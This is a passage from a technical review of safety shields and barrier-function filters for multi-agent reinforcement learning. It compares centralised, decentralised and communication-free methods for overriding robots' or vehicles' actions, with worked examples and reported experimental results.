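The extra braking does add a safety margin, though. If the right car carries on, both cars have to brake at full strength from the next step, and they stop with no distance to spare. If both brake immediately, they keep three cells in reserve, which would absorb a small error in the braking model. The objective of overriding as few robots as possible counts only overrides at the present step, so it leaves out both this reserve and the reduction in later overrides.

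### What per-agent switching gained over team-wide backup

Zhang and colleagues compared the two responses in simulation. They used MADDPG, without shields, to train teams of three or four robots to reach assigned goals in a square arena with three or four obstacles. The reward penalized collisions and distance from the goals, and added a bonus for arriving. They then ran the same learned policies without a shield, with team-wide backup, and with MAMPS, averaging the results over 500 episodes of up to 300 steps. They measured the share of robots that stayed safe for a whole episode and the share that reached their goal at any point during it.

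Without a shield, the policies were often unsafe, even though training penalized collisions. With four robots and four obstacles, fewer than half of the robots got through an episode safely. Both shields kept every robot safe in every episode, as expected from the proof, because they used the simulator's exact dynamics.

Robots reached their goals far more often with MAMPS than with team-wide backup, in many cases about ten times as often. MAMPS came close to the unshielded policies with three robots but fell well below them with four. Zhang and colleagues suspect that conflicts between robots become much more frequent in the larger team, so robots spend more time braking. They report these values only in charts, so the comparisons are approximate.

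Team-wide backup returns control only when the learned actions of the entire team pass the check together, which helps explain the large gap. If one robot is in front of an obstacle and its learned action is always to drive into it, the check fails at every step and the whole team stays stopped until the episode ends. Under MAMPS, the same robot blocks only itself and any robots stuck behind it. Even without such a blockage, the chance that all robots pass at once falls as the team grows. If each of four robots independently needed to brake in 30 per cent of steps, a team with team-wide backup could move in only about 24 per cent of steps.

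Two features of the experiment complicate the comparison with the unshielded policies. A robot that collided could still count as having reached its goal, so this measure did not penalize the unshielded policies for crashes. The robots' brakes were also weak. At the stated top speed of 3 and maximum braking of 1, a robot needs 4.5 units of distance to stop, but the arena is only 2 units wide. A shield that ensures the robots can always stop has to keep them far below top speed, however well they coordinate, so the weak brakes may account for some of the lost performance.

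A more recent experiment counted collisions differently and found that shields helped. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, tested ten deliberately unsafe driving policies on a roundabout with 16 vehicles and an intersection with 12. A vehicle that collided lost its route and restarted elsewhere. Without a filter, 0.87 vehicles per second reached their exits. With a version of model predictive shielding that makes individual vehicles brake, 1.18 did, and there were no collisions in 60 one-minute runs. Whether a shield appears to reduce performance therefore depends partly on whether the performance measure penalizes crashes.

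The same experiment shows that full braking is often unnecessary. Model predictive shielding put vehicles on backup 65.7 times per 1,000 agent-steps, where one agent-step is one vehicle acting for one time step. Xu and colleagues' filter, which first looks for a small change to the proposed action and brakes fully only if that fails, needed the backup 3.3 times. Throughput was nearly the same, at 1.18 against 1.20 vehicles per second, so the extra braking slowed this traffic very little.

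### Noise and missing information

Li and Bastani estimate how far random disturbances could push a robot off its planned braking path at each future step. They accept a state only if the path stays safe with that much room around it.

Suppose noise can shift each car's braking path by half a cell. Two cars could then end up one cell closer than planned, so the shield must require a planned gap of 2 instead of 1. In the head-on case, braking one car no longer passes the check, so both must brake, as the greedy loop had already decided. In the line of cars, braking A and B is still enough because their planned gaps leave enough room. Greater uncertainty therefore requires larger margins, which can require overriding more agents.

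*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also drops the assumption that the designer knows the dynamics. Its method learns them with Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate how uncertain their predictions are. A state counts as ε-recoverable if the backup policy succeeds from there with probability at least 1 − ε. The risk of failure over a whole run is at most the sum of the ε values for its steps. Over 300 steps, an ε of one in 10,000 per step gives a total risk of at most 3 per cent, but an ε of one in 100 gives no useful bound because the sum exceeds 1. The checks take up most of the training time if the shield runs at every step.

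Both methods protect a single controlled system. In a team, one check would have to cover every robot and every pair of robots, and the greedy loop would repeat that check several times per time step.

Zhang and colleagues left partial observation to future work. It is difficult because a robot cannot simulate the braking of a neighbour it does not observe. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses the problem with local shields instead of backup policies. One of its shields prevented all collisions and still let agents reach their targets. Another was so cautious that trained agents did only slightly better under it than agents acting at random.

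### Checks without a central computer

Later work has reduced the need for a central computer. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* describes one online method in which nearby agents form a group and exchange their planned paths for the next k steps. They resolve conflicts in a fixed order of priority, and an agent may disturb a higher-priority agent only if it finds no other solution. The method still assumes deterministic dynamics and immediate communication, and computing safe actions online can be slow.

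*R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) avoids the need to search for the agents that must brake. Each robot follows a committed trajectory, which ends in a backup manoeuvre and is safe for all future time. From time to time, a robot collects its neighbours' committed trajectories and tries to replace its own. It plans a path towards its goal and looks for the longest stretch it can follow before it must begin a backup manoeuvre. If the resulting trajectory is safe against all the neighbours' committed trajectories, the robot commits to it and broadcasts it. If no version is safe, the robot keeps its old trajectory and eventually carries out the backup manoeuvre at the end of it, while the others carry on.

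In this scheme, a robot that falls back cannot make its neighbours unsafe, because they have already planned around its backup manoeuvre. Suppose cars A, B and C have each committed to braking now, which would stop them at positions 3, 0 and −8, and each tests a new plan to hold its speed for one more step. A's new plan ends in the obstacle, so A rejects it. B's new plan ends at position 3, where A is committed to stop, so B rejects it too. C's new plan is compatible with B's old one, so C commits to it. The outcome is the same as under MAMPS, but each car decides for itself and no computer has to trace the cascade.

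A drawback is that a robot's options depend on the order in which the robots plan. On a clear road, if A plans first, it could hold its speed, and then B could too. But if B plans first, it has to assume that A will brake, so it rejects a plan that would have been safe a moment later. Longer plans and frequent replanning reduce this problem. But neighbours must not replan at the same moment, because each could then commit to a path that conflicts with the other's.

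Vielmetti and colleagues also limit how far a robot has to communicate. A committed trajectory must stay within a radius R of where the robot planned it. If two robots later collide, they must have been less than 3R + δ apart when the second one planned, where δ is the minimum distance between robots. Each robot's trajectory accounts for one R, and the third R covers how far the first robot may have moved before the second one planned. A communication range of 3R + δ is therefore enough to guarantee safety for the whole team.

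The method was tested on simulated vehicles that move at constant speed and cannot stop, like small aircraft. The backup manoeuvre was to circle, and the circles of different vehicles had to stay apart permanently. With up to 128 vehicles in a city-like map, five runs per setting produced no safety violations. All vehicles reached their goals except in the largest setting, where 3 per cent failed because a group blocked one another. By comparison, a planner that looks only a limited distance ahead kept 16 vehicles safe 37.5 per cent of the time when their communication range was short. The vehicles followed a conventional path planner, whereas a learned policy would first have to be simulated forward to produce a plan that the other vehicles can check.

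All of this works only if the agents start with a safe set of trajectories. In *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), a related method by the same three researchers for aircraft flying in formation, the agents construct their first trajectories one after another, each accounting for the earlier ones. If any agent fails to find a trajectory, the method cannot start. In R3R, agents join one at a time, and each must have a valid trajectory before joining.

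Xu and colleagues' filter needs even less communication. Each vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per time step. The backup policy is to brake while steering along the route. Because it depends only on the broadcast state and route, every vehicle can calculate where its neighbours would stop. Each vehicle may deviate from its own braking path by a limited share of the spare distance between it and a neighbour. If both vehicles keep to their shares, the pair stays safe without either knowing what the other is about to do. The guarantee assumes that messages arrive reliably and without delay, and that every vehicle takes part.

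They also built a centralised version, which lets us measure how much of the over-braking seen in the head-on example occurs in traffic. When a pair of vehicles fails the final check, the centralised filter puts both on backup, whereas the decentralised filter lets each vehicle put only itself on backup. Both filters prevented all collisions and achieved nearly the same throughput, but the centralised filter used the backup 7.4 times per 1,000 agent-steps, compared with 3.3 for the decentralised one. The centralised filter also became too slow for the 100-millisecond control cycle at 20 vehicles, while the decentralised filter averaged 8 milliseconds with 50 vehicles.

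## How are continuous actions corrected, and can one agent bear the whole correction?

A safety filter can change a continuous action, such as a speed or an acceleration, by just enough to restore safety. Xu and colleagues' traffic filter, one of many that use control barrier functions, works this way. A shield on a grid instead swaps one action for another, and a backup policy takes over a robot's controls completely.

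### The barrier condition

A control barrier function gives every state x a safety margin h(x), which is negative in unsafe states and zero or positive in safe ones. For two robots, h can be the distance between them minus the smallest distance allowed. The filter limits how fast this margin may shrink. In the linear form that *Risk-aware Safe Control for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via Dynamic Responsibility Allocation* (2023) uses, the condition is

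dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a rate constant that the designer chooses. Robots that are far apart may approach each other quickly, and at h = 0 the margin may not shrink at all. Even if the robots always approach as fast as the condition allows, h decays exponentially and never reaches zero, so a system that starts safe stays safe. For a controller that acts in time steps, the corresponding rule is that h may lose at most a fixed fraction of its value per step.

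To find the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, set it up for a team as follows:

minimise ‖u₁ − û₁‖² + … + ‖u_N − û_N‖²

subject to the barrier condition for every pair of robots and the acceleration limits of each robot. Here ûᵢ is the action that robot i proposes and uᵢ is the action it executes. If the proposals already satisfy every constraint, the filter leaves them alone. Otherwise, it finds the nearest joint action that does. Like a discrete shield, it interferes as little as possible, but it measures the size of the changes, whereas the fewest-agents rule counts the agents changed. This affects who has to give way.

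### Two agents on a line

Agent 1 drives right at 1 m/s and agent 2 drives left towards it at 1 m/s, so û₁ = +1 and û₂ = −1. The margin between them is 0.5 m, and γ is 1 per second. Since the margin changes at the rate u₂ − u₁, the barrier condition is

u₂ − u₁ ≥ −0.5.

The proposals give −2, which misses the limit by 1.5. The filter can make up this shortfall in many ways.

| Correction | u₁ | u₂ | Sum of squared changes |
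|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +0.25 | −0.25 | 1.125 |
| Changing agent 2 costs twice as much | 0 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| Agent 1 alone | −0.5 | −1 | 2.25 |

With equal weights, the program splits the correction evenly, because squaring penalizes one large change more than two small ones. Correcting agent 1 alone doubles the total squared change.

A designer can shift the correction between agents by minimising w₁(u₁ − û₁)² + w₂(u₂ − û₂)². Agent 1 then makes up the fraction w₂/(w₁ + w₂) of the shortfall. If w₂ is nine times w₁, agent 1 makes up 90 per cent and reverses at 0.35 m/s, while agent 2 slows only to 0.85 m/s. No finite weight leaves agent 2 completely unchanged, so overriding agent 1 alone requires the added constraint u₂ = −1. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) calls an agent more responsible the further it is willing to deviate from its desired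 action to avoid a collision, which corresponds to a lower weight here.

If agent 1 bears the whole correction, it has to back away at 0.5 m/s and keep retreating for as long as agent 2 keeps coming. Since u₁ may be at most h − 1, the retreat speeds up towards 1 m/s as the margin shrinks. If agent 1 cannot reverse, it can at best stop, and the margin then shrinks at 1 m/s, twice the permitted rate. No correction of agent 1 alone satisfies the condition in that case, so agent 2 has to slow to 0.5 m/s as well. *Collaborative Safe Formation Control for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) addresses this situation by having agents communicate their safety needs, so that neighbours can help an agent whose own action cannot keep it safe.

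### Dividing a constraint between two agents

The joint program needs every agent's state and proposal, and it has one constraint for each pair of agents, or 190 for a team of 20. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found that each solution for a team of that size took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available in each control step. A decentralised filter avoids the joint program by splitting each pair's constraint into two, so that each agent can solve its own small program.

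*GJK-CBF* (2026), a filter for robots with convex shapes, gives one robot a share β of the permitted decrease in the margin and the other the share 1 − β. For the two agents on the line, this gives

u₁ ≤ 0.5β and u₂ ≥ −0.5(1 − β).

Together, the two limits imply u₂ − u₁ ≥ −0.5, so any β between 0 and 1 is safe. With β = ½, the agents drive at +0.25 and −0.25, as they did under the joint program with equal weights. With β = 1, agent 1 may drive at 0.5 m/s and agent 2 has to stop. A larger share therefore gives an agent more freedom.

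No value of β in this range lets agent 2 keep its speed, because 1 m/s is twice the total allowed for the pair. A filter that divides constraints this way therefore has to correct both agents, although correcting agent 1 alone would also be safe. The fixed division can also restrict agents more than safety requires. If agent 2 proposed to stand still, a joint program would let agent 1 approach at 0.5 m/s, but an equal split would limit it to 0.25 m/s.

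Designers can choose shares that suit the robots. Wang and colleagues divide each constraint in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits, so the more agile robot gets the larger part of the permitted actions. If a robot doesn't know its neighbours' limits, it estimates them from local measurements. In *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019), either the designer fixes the shares in advance, so the robots need not communicate, or neighbouring robots agree on them.

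However the correction is shared, each agent relies on the other to respect its limit. Suppose agent 2 ignores its limit and continues at 1 m/s, while agent 1 follows the equal split and slows as the margin shrinks. The margin reaches zero after about 0.45 seconds, even though agent 1 has obeyed its constraint throughout.

The margin that Wang and colleagues use for robots with inertia also depends on both robots cooperating. They require enough distance for both to brake, v²/(2(a₁ + a₂)), where v is the speed at which the robots approach each other and a₁ and a₂ are their maximum decelerations. If v is 4 m/s and each robot can decelerate by 2 m/s², they need 2 metres. If only one robot responds, it needs 4 metres to bring v to zero, and it may have to reverse to do so.

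Making a single agent enforce the whole constraint against the worst its neighbour might do can reduce this dependence. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) uses an integer program to decide which agent enforces each pair's constraint, and its safety argument assumes a bound on the neighbour's input. On the line, agent 1 could assume only that agent 2 never drives towards it faster than 1 m/s. It would then have to back away at 0.5 m/s even if agent 2 had just stopped, because agent 2 might move again.

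### When the program has no solution

If agents control their velocities directly and can stop instantly, stopping all of them always satisfies the barrier condition from a safe state, so the program always has a solution. With inertia, a solution is no longer guaranteed. A condition that checks only one step ahead may trigger braking too late, as may a dynamic shield with too short a horizon.

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary car. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the margin may shrink by at most 20 per cent per step. The car covers 1 metre per step, so the condition allows it to hold its speed until the margin falls to 5 metres. If its brakes slow it by 6 m/s each second, it needs about 8.3 metres to stop, so the filter intervenes too late for braking to prevent a crash.

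The designer could allow less shrinkage per step. At 6 per cent, the filter would start to slow the car at about 17 metres, and the brakes would be just strong enough. But at 50 km/h, the same setting would require more deceleration than the brakes can provide, so the program would have no solution even though the car could still stop in time.

Gadipudi and colleagues handle such cases by adding slack, which lets the program violate a constraint with a large penalty. The filter then always returns an action, but that action may not satisfy the safety condition. They use hard constraints for robots with direct velocity control and slack for robots with inertia.

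Constraints can also conflict, especially if only one agent may change its action. Suppose a third agent stands still behind agent 1, with a margin of 0.2 m between them. Agent 1 may then reverse at no more than 0.2 m/s. But if agent 2 holds its speed, agent 1 has to reverse at 0.5 m/s or faster. No speed for agent 1 satisfies both constraints, although each can be satisfied on its own.

When a quadratic program fails like this, the solver reports only that it found no solution. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, derive a number that also shows where the conflict lies. Write each constraint as cₖ(u) ≥ 0. Their feasibility reserve is

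M = min over λ of max over u of λ₁c₁(u) + … + λ_Kc_K(u),

where the λs are non-negative weights that sum to 1, and u ranges over the actions the agents can physically take. The program has a solution exactly when M is at least zero. If M is negative, the constraints with positive weight at the minimum form the conflict.

For agent 1, the two constraints are −0.5 − u₁ ≥ 0 and u₁ + 0.2 ≥ 0. Averaging their left-hand sides cancels u₁ and gives −0.15, so no action by agent 1 can satisfy both, even with a stronger motor. If the filter may also slow agent 2, both constraints can be met. With equal weights, agents 1 and 2 again drive at +0.25 and −0.25, and the agent behind them doesn't have to move.

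Sah and Keshavan use the same calculation to divide constraints between agents, choosing the shares that give the agent with the least room to manoeuvre as much room as possible. In 320 paired simulations, this reduced the proportion of control steps without a solution from about 50 to 6.2 per cent, and the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24 out of 160 (15 per cent). A positive reserve does not ensure that the program will have a solution a moment later, because the reserve describes a single instant.

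### Keeping a solution available at every step

A filter is recursively feasible if applying one of its solutions always leads to a state where the program has a solution again. Xu and colleagues achieve this by redefining the barrier function as the smallest margin that would occur if every vehicle followed its backup policy to a standstill. They call this the backup value B and let it shrink by at most a fraction λ at each step.

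In the example of the car approaching a stationary one, B is roughly the current margin minus the 8.3 metres needed to stop. At a margin of 12 metres, B is 3.7 metres. Holding the car's speed for one more step would reduce B by 1 metre, which λ = 0.5 permits. When the margin reaches about 10.3 metres, B is 2 metres and the filter begins to slow the car. The filter therefore acts earlier than a shield that intervenes only at the last safe moment, and can brake more gently at first.

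As in MAMPS, a team that starts in a recoverable state can always fall back on joint braking. Braking does not reduce B, so the program always has a solution. With λ = 1, the condition only requires B to remain non-negative, which is the test model predictive shielding uses.

For the decentralised version, Xu and colleagues had to divide the permitted loss of margin differently from earlier filters. Splitting it in half is exact in continuous time, but during a finite time step the two vehicles' movements interact, and two deviations that are acceptable separately can together use up too much space. They therefore measure both deviations along one direction, fixed from the vehicles' predicted braking positions, so that any shares that sum to 1 are safe. The larger share goes to the vehicle that has the other in front of it. When one car follows another 10 metres ahead in the same direction,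 their formula gives the rear car about 76 per cent. An equal split would reserve half for the front car, even though that car is moving away and little of its share would be used.

They tested these choices in roundabout and intersection experiments. The last column of the table shows the number of runs in which the vehicles reached at least one unrecoverable state.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee |
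|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 |
| One step ahead, exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 |
| One step ahead, published filter with fewest collisions | 0.25 | 60 of 60 |
| Braking over a fixed horizon, equal split | 0 | 14 of 60 |
| Braking to a standstill, equal split | 0 | 4 of 60 |
| Braking to a standstill, approximate vehicle shapes | 0 | 0 of 60 |
| Xu and colleagues' full filter | 0 | 0 of 60 |

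The filters that looked one step ahead needed slack in 18 to 59 per cent of steps, and each of their collisions followed a step in which the program had no solution. Looking ahead to a standstill solved the problem even with approximate vehicle shapes, whereas using more accurate shapes did not. The equal split caused no collisions in these runs but lost the guarantee in four of them.

Xu and colleagues also replaced 1,264 recorded human-driven vehicles on a German roundabout with simulated ones, which used policies trained further with the filter. The simulated vehicles had no collisions over 115 km, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. Most of the time saved came from stopping less often before entering. The filter ignores right of way, so an entering vehicle may pull out whenever that passes the filter's safety check, even if a circulating vehicle then has to brake.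 In one case, a circulating vehicle slowed from 8.8 to about 3 m/s so that another could enter without waiting. The comparison therefore partly reflects a different rule about who gives way and the vehicles' knowledge of one another's routes. The median vehicle's jerk, a measure of abrupt changes in acceleration, was about four times as high as for human drivers.

The recordings contained only cars and vans. Xu and colleagues leave pedestrians, cyclists and mixed traffic with human drivers to future work.

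### The smallest correction now can cost more later

Even a filter that always finds a solution may intervene more than necessary over a whole run. In the two-agent example with equal weights, both agents keep proposing to drive forward, so the filter corrects them at every step. As the margin approaches zero, it cancels almost all of each agent's proposed speed, and they nearly stop. If there were room to pass, steering one agent aside early could require a larger correction at first but avoid the later ones.

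Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, tested this idea on one simulated quadrotor flying past two fixed obstacles. They trained a neural network to estimate W(x), the smallest total intervention that the filter would still need from state x onwards. Each intervention costs the squared difference between the proposed and executed commands. The filter then prefers actions for which

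W(next state) − W(current state) + current intervention cost

stays below a chosen tolerance. An intervention now is worthwhile if it reduces the expected later cost by about as much or more. The filter may exceed this tolerance at a price, but it may never violate the barrier condition. Errors in the network can therefore make the flight less efficient without removing the safety guarantee, provided that the barrier condition always has a solution.

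The new filter reduced the mean total intervention by 49.5 per cent, from 200.5 with the usual filter to 101.3, across 100 combinations of starting position and velocity not used in training. The total fell in all 100 cases. Two other networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave reductions of 50.6 and 49.2 per cent. In one flight, the usual filter left the first command unchanged, and its total intervention reached 218.0. The new filter made a correction of 0.72 at the start and finished with a total of 93.6. It also kept the quadrotor at least 22 centimetres from the obstacles, compared with 6 centimetres for the usual filter.

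A filter that planned 15 steps ahead reduced the mean cost further, to 83.8, but took about 25 milliseconds per step instead of 3.3. The learned estimate is a faster substitute for planning. It may not work in other settings, however, because the obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing.

The method in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also intervenes before the last moment. It blends the learned action with a safe one and gives the safe action more weight as the risk rises. It too controls a single agent.

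Future corrections would be harder to estimate for a team. W assumes a fixed controller whose future proposals depend only on the current state. With several learning agents, the size of later corrections to one agent would also depend on what the others propose, so an estimate could become outdated whenever any agent changed its policy. The filter would also have to decide whether to make a large early correction to one agent to spare the others smaller ones.

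## Can each agent be shielded without communicating with the others?

Even Xu and colleagues' decentralised traffic filter relies on vehicles broadcasting their states and routes at every time step. Melcer's *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* (2025) points out that agents also need to act safely when hardware fails or interference blocks the radio. A designer can therefore give each agent its own shield, which uses only what that agent observes. The designer must then decide before the run which agent will give way to which, because the agents cannot negotiate when they meet.

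### Why a central shield needs messages

An action's safety can depend on what the other agents choose at the same moment, as with orange's move left in the corridor. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives the example of a rule that an even number of agents must pick a certain action. No agent can tell from its own choice alone whether the team is obeying that rule.

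A shield must also track its own state, which can depend on actions that some agents did not observe. Suppose several agents each control a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds, and an open valve sometimes lets no water through. Each agent observes the flow through every valve, but not whether its teammates' valves are open. If no water comes out of a valve, it may be closed or it may be open but dry. The shield can be in a different state in each case, so an agent that sees only the flow may not know what its shield should allow next.

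Shields that run separately on each agent therefore need two properties:

- The action sets must be independent. In every situation, agent i has a set Dᵢ of allowed actions, and every joint action in D₁ × … × Dₙ is safe. Melcer and colleagues call a shield with this property Cartesian.
- The shield must be unambiguous. From the shield's current state and the next observation, every agent can work out the shield's next state without knowing what the others did.

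### Building the sets one action at a time

Searching directly for individual shields is hard and may even be undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case. Melcer and colleagues first compute a centralised shield, then split it into individual shields before the agents start. If no centralised shield exists, no individual shields can exist either.

The simplest split fixes one safe joint action for every situation. The team is then safe, but the agents have no choices left and nothing to learn. The algorithm uses such a joint action as its starting point and adds to it. For each shield state and observation, it proceeds as follows:

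1. Pick any safe joint action (a₁, …, aₙ) and set Dᵢ = {aᵢ} for every agent.
2. Go through the agents in some order. For each action that an agent does not yet have, list every joint action that combines it with the actions now in the other agents' sets.
3. Add the action if all these combinations are safe and none makes the next shield state ambiguous. Otherwise, reject it.

Suppose blue is in cell 2 of the corridor and orange is in cell 4, with cell 3 free between them. Of the nine joint actions, only (right, left) is unsafe, because it would put both agents in cell 3. The algorithm starts from (stay, stay) and considers blue's actions first.

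| Candidate | New combinations (blue, orange) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Blue moves left | (left, stay) | Add |
| Blue moves right | (right, stay) | Add |
| Orange moves left | (left, left), (stay, left), (right, left) | Reject, because (right, left) is unsafe |
| Orange moves right | (left, right), (stay, right), (right, right) | Add |

Blue gets all three actions, and orange may stay or move right. These sets allow six of the eight safe joint actions. If the algorithm had considered orange first, orange could have entered cell 3 and blue could not. The agent whose actions the algorithm considers first has right of way, and the other may only take actions that are safe whichever allowed action the first agent takes. Melcer compares this to drivers at a stop sign, who all know the order of priority without talking to one another. The lower-priority agent always keeps at least one safe action,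 since the algorithm never removes the joint action it started from.

The result also depends on which joint action the algorithm starts from. If blue and orange are side by side, with room behind both, only six joint actions are safe. Starting from (stay, stay), the algorithm lets each agent stay or retreat, regardless of which agent it considers first, which allows four of the six. Starting from (left, right), it allows the first agent all three actions but lets the other only retreat, which allows three. Either way, the agents lose some coordinated moves that a centralised shield would permit.

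In the corridor, the next distance between the agents fully determines the shield's next state, so that state is never ambiguous. In a worked example by Melcer and colleagues, the algorithm rejects one action because it could lead to either of two shield states, and the same observation could occur in both.

The algorithm may also shuffle the order of the agents for each situation, so that the same agent does not always have right of way. The agents still don't need to communicate, because the shuffling happens before the run and all their shields are built from the same result.

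### How much freedom and reward the agents lost

Melcer and colleagues tested their method with two agents on the ISR, MIT, Pentagon and SUNY maps, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had also used. Each agent has five actions, so there are 25 joint actions. The centralised shield allowed an average of 23.30 of them per shield state, and the independent sets allowed 22.07, or about 95 per cent as many. These averages include many states where the agents are far apart and need no restriction. The independent sets exclude more safe joint actions when the agents are close together. In the corridor, with one free cell between the agents, the sets kept only three quarters of the safe joint actions.

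The agents trained with independent Q-learning for 2.5 million time steps, in ten runs per setting. The table shows the average return after training and the number of collisions per 100 test episodes without a shield. Agents with either kind of shield had no collisions.

| Map | Starting positions | Central shield | Independent sets | No shield | Collisions without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
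| ISR | Fixed | 90.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 12.3 |
| MIT | Fixed | 72.0 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 0 |
| Pentagon | Fixed | 89.0 | 82.0 | 89.7 | 4.8 |
| SUNY | Fixed | 83.3 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 0 |
| ISR | Random | 78.6 | 76.1 | 83.6 | 2.0 |
| MIT | Random | 82.6 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon | Random | 88.4 | 80.3 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
| SUNY | Random | 78.1 | 73.1 | 77.3 | 0.4 |

Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield consistently does better and that most differences are within the margin of error. The results for fixed starting positions support this, since each kind did better on some maps. But with random starting positions, agents with independent sets scored 8 points lower on Pentagon and 5 points lower on SUNY, and both gaps are more than twice the standard error. Giving up communication may therefore have reduced these agents' reward, even though their sets were almost as large on average.

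A second test used two particles with momentum, which had to avoid colliding while staying within 10 units of each other along each axis. When the agents observed positions and velocities, the two kinds of shield gave the same return. When the agents observed only positions, independent sets scored 10 to 12 points higher than the centralised shield, which is surprising because the independent sets allow fewer actions.

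Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, suggest that a centralised shield might be harder to learn with because it can allow an action at one moment and block it at the next for reasons the agent cannot observe, so the environment seems to keep changing. But when they repeated the position-only test with random starts, the same decomposition method scored 26.0 in discounted return and the centralised shield scored 29.7, a difference well within the noise. The decomposition method's earlier advantage is therefore weak evidence for this explanation.

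The method still requires computing a centralised shield first. For two agents on the grid maps, that shield had 71,130 states before the researchers removed duplicates and unreachable ones. Computing it took about five minutes, and splitting it into individual shields took less than 30 seconds. Melcer and colleagues also report that several versions of their environment abstractions contained "subtle but serious bugs". Any such error in the centralised shield carries over to the individual shields.

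### When agents observe different things

The decomposition requires all agents to observe the same safety-relevant information so that they can agree on the shield's state. In many tasks, however, an agent sees only its own surroundings, so its observation may be consistent with several states of the environment, and each agent may be uncertain about different things.

Melcer and colleagues extended the approach to such tasks. For every state q, they choose independent action sets, and A_i(q) is the set for agent i. When agent i receives observation o, it may take only the actions that are allowed in every state that could have produced o:

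Dᵢ(o) = the intersection of A_i(q) over all states q in which agent i might observe o.

The agent therefore acts more cautiously the less it knows about the state. If in one possible state it may move left or stay, and in another it may stay or move right, it has to stay. The team remains safe because every action left to each agent is also allowed in the true state.

The intersection may also be empty, leaving the agent with no allowed action. Melcer and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that can each choose a₀ or a₁. In state s₀ they must choose the same action, and in state s₁ they must choose different ones. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the designer makes agent 1 always choose a₀, agent 2 has to choose a₀ in s₀ and a₁ in s₁, which it cannot do without knowing the state. To keep the team safe, the designer has to fix agent 2's action instead, for example at a₀, and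 let agent 1 choose the safe action for each state.

Melcer explains that having each agent reason about what the others know quickly becomes unmanageable. Suppose agent 1 knows that the state is A or C, and agent 2 would consider both A and B possible if the state were A. Agent 1 can rule out B, but agent 2 cannot, so agent 2 has to plan for what agent 1 would do in B. Agent 1 must then take account of its own behaviour in B, even though it knows that B is not the current state. This may bring in further states, and so on.

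Melcer and colleagues avoid this by choosing the action sets for all states together before the run. They translate the choice into a formula with true-or-false variables and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that finds values that make such a formula true or proves that there are none. The formula has three kinds of constraints:

- For each state, the solver must select one of the possible combinations of independent action sets.
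- If the selected combination forbids an agent's action, that action must be unavailable under every observation the agent might receive in that state.
- Every observation must leave the agent at least one action.

If the solver finds no solution, the designer can let the agents remember earlier observations. A particle that sees only positions can work out velocities from two successive positions, which rules out many states. But longer memories can make the computation grow exponentially. And since the general problem is undecidable, the method sometimes fails even though a safe shield exists.

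In one experiment, the agents saw each other only within two steps. Beyond that distance, they could not collide in a single time step, so the states an agent could not tell apart allowed the same actions. Simple intersections were therefore enough, without a search using the SAT solver. The shielded agents never collided and earned a return of 61.1, compared with 61.8 under a centralised shield. Without a shield, agents earned 5.6 and committed 113.4 safety violations per 100 episodes.

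In a harder task, the agents had to move at every step and normally saw only neighbouring cells. Each had a flashlight that let it see up to five cells away for one time step and then needed several steps to recharge. As *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding* (Tripakis and Amato, 2024) describes, an agent still knows roughly where its teammate is one step after the flash, but a step later the teammate could be in many positions, so the shield has to become more restrictive.

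The next table gives the returns in this task. "One-step memory" means the shield used the previous observation as well as the current one.

| Grid | Recharge steps | No memory | One-step memory | Central shield | No shield (violations per 100 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6 × 6 | 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 6 × 6 | 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
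| 6 × 6 | 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |
| 10 × 10 | 3 | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 18.3 (9.3) |

On the smaller grid, the gap in return between the centralised shield and individual shields with memory grew from about 10 points to 47 as the recharge time increased. Communication therefore helps much more in this task than on the maps where every agent could see the others. On the larger grid, the individual shields did better, but returns with the centralised shield and without any shield varied widely between runs, with standard errors between 11 and 20 points.

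### Shields that track what an agent might be facing

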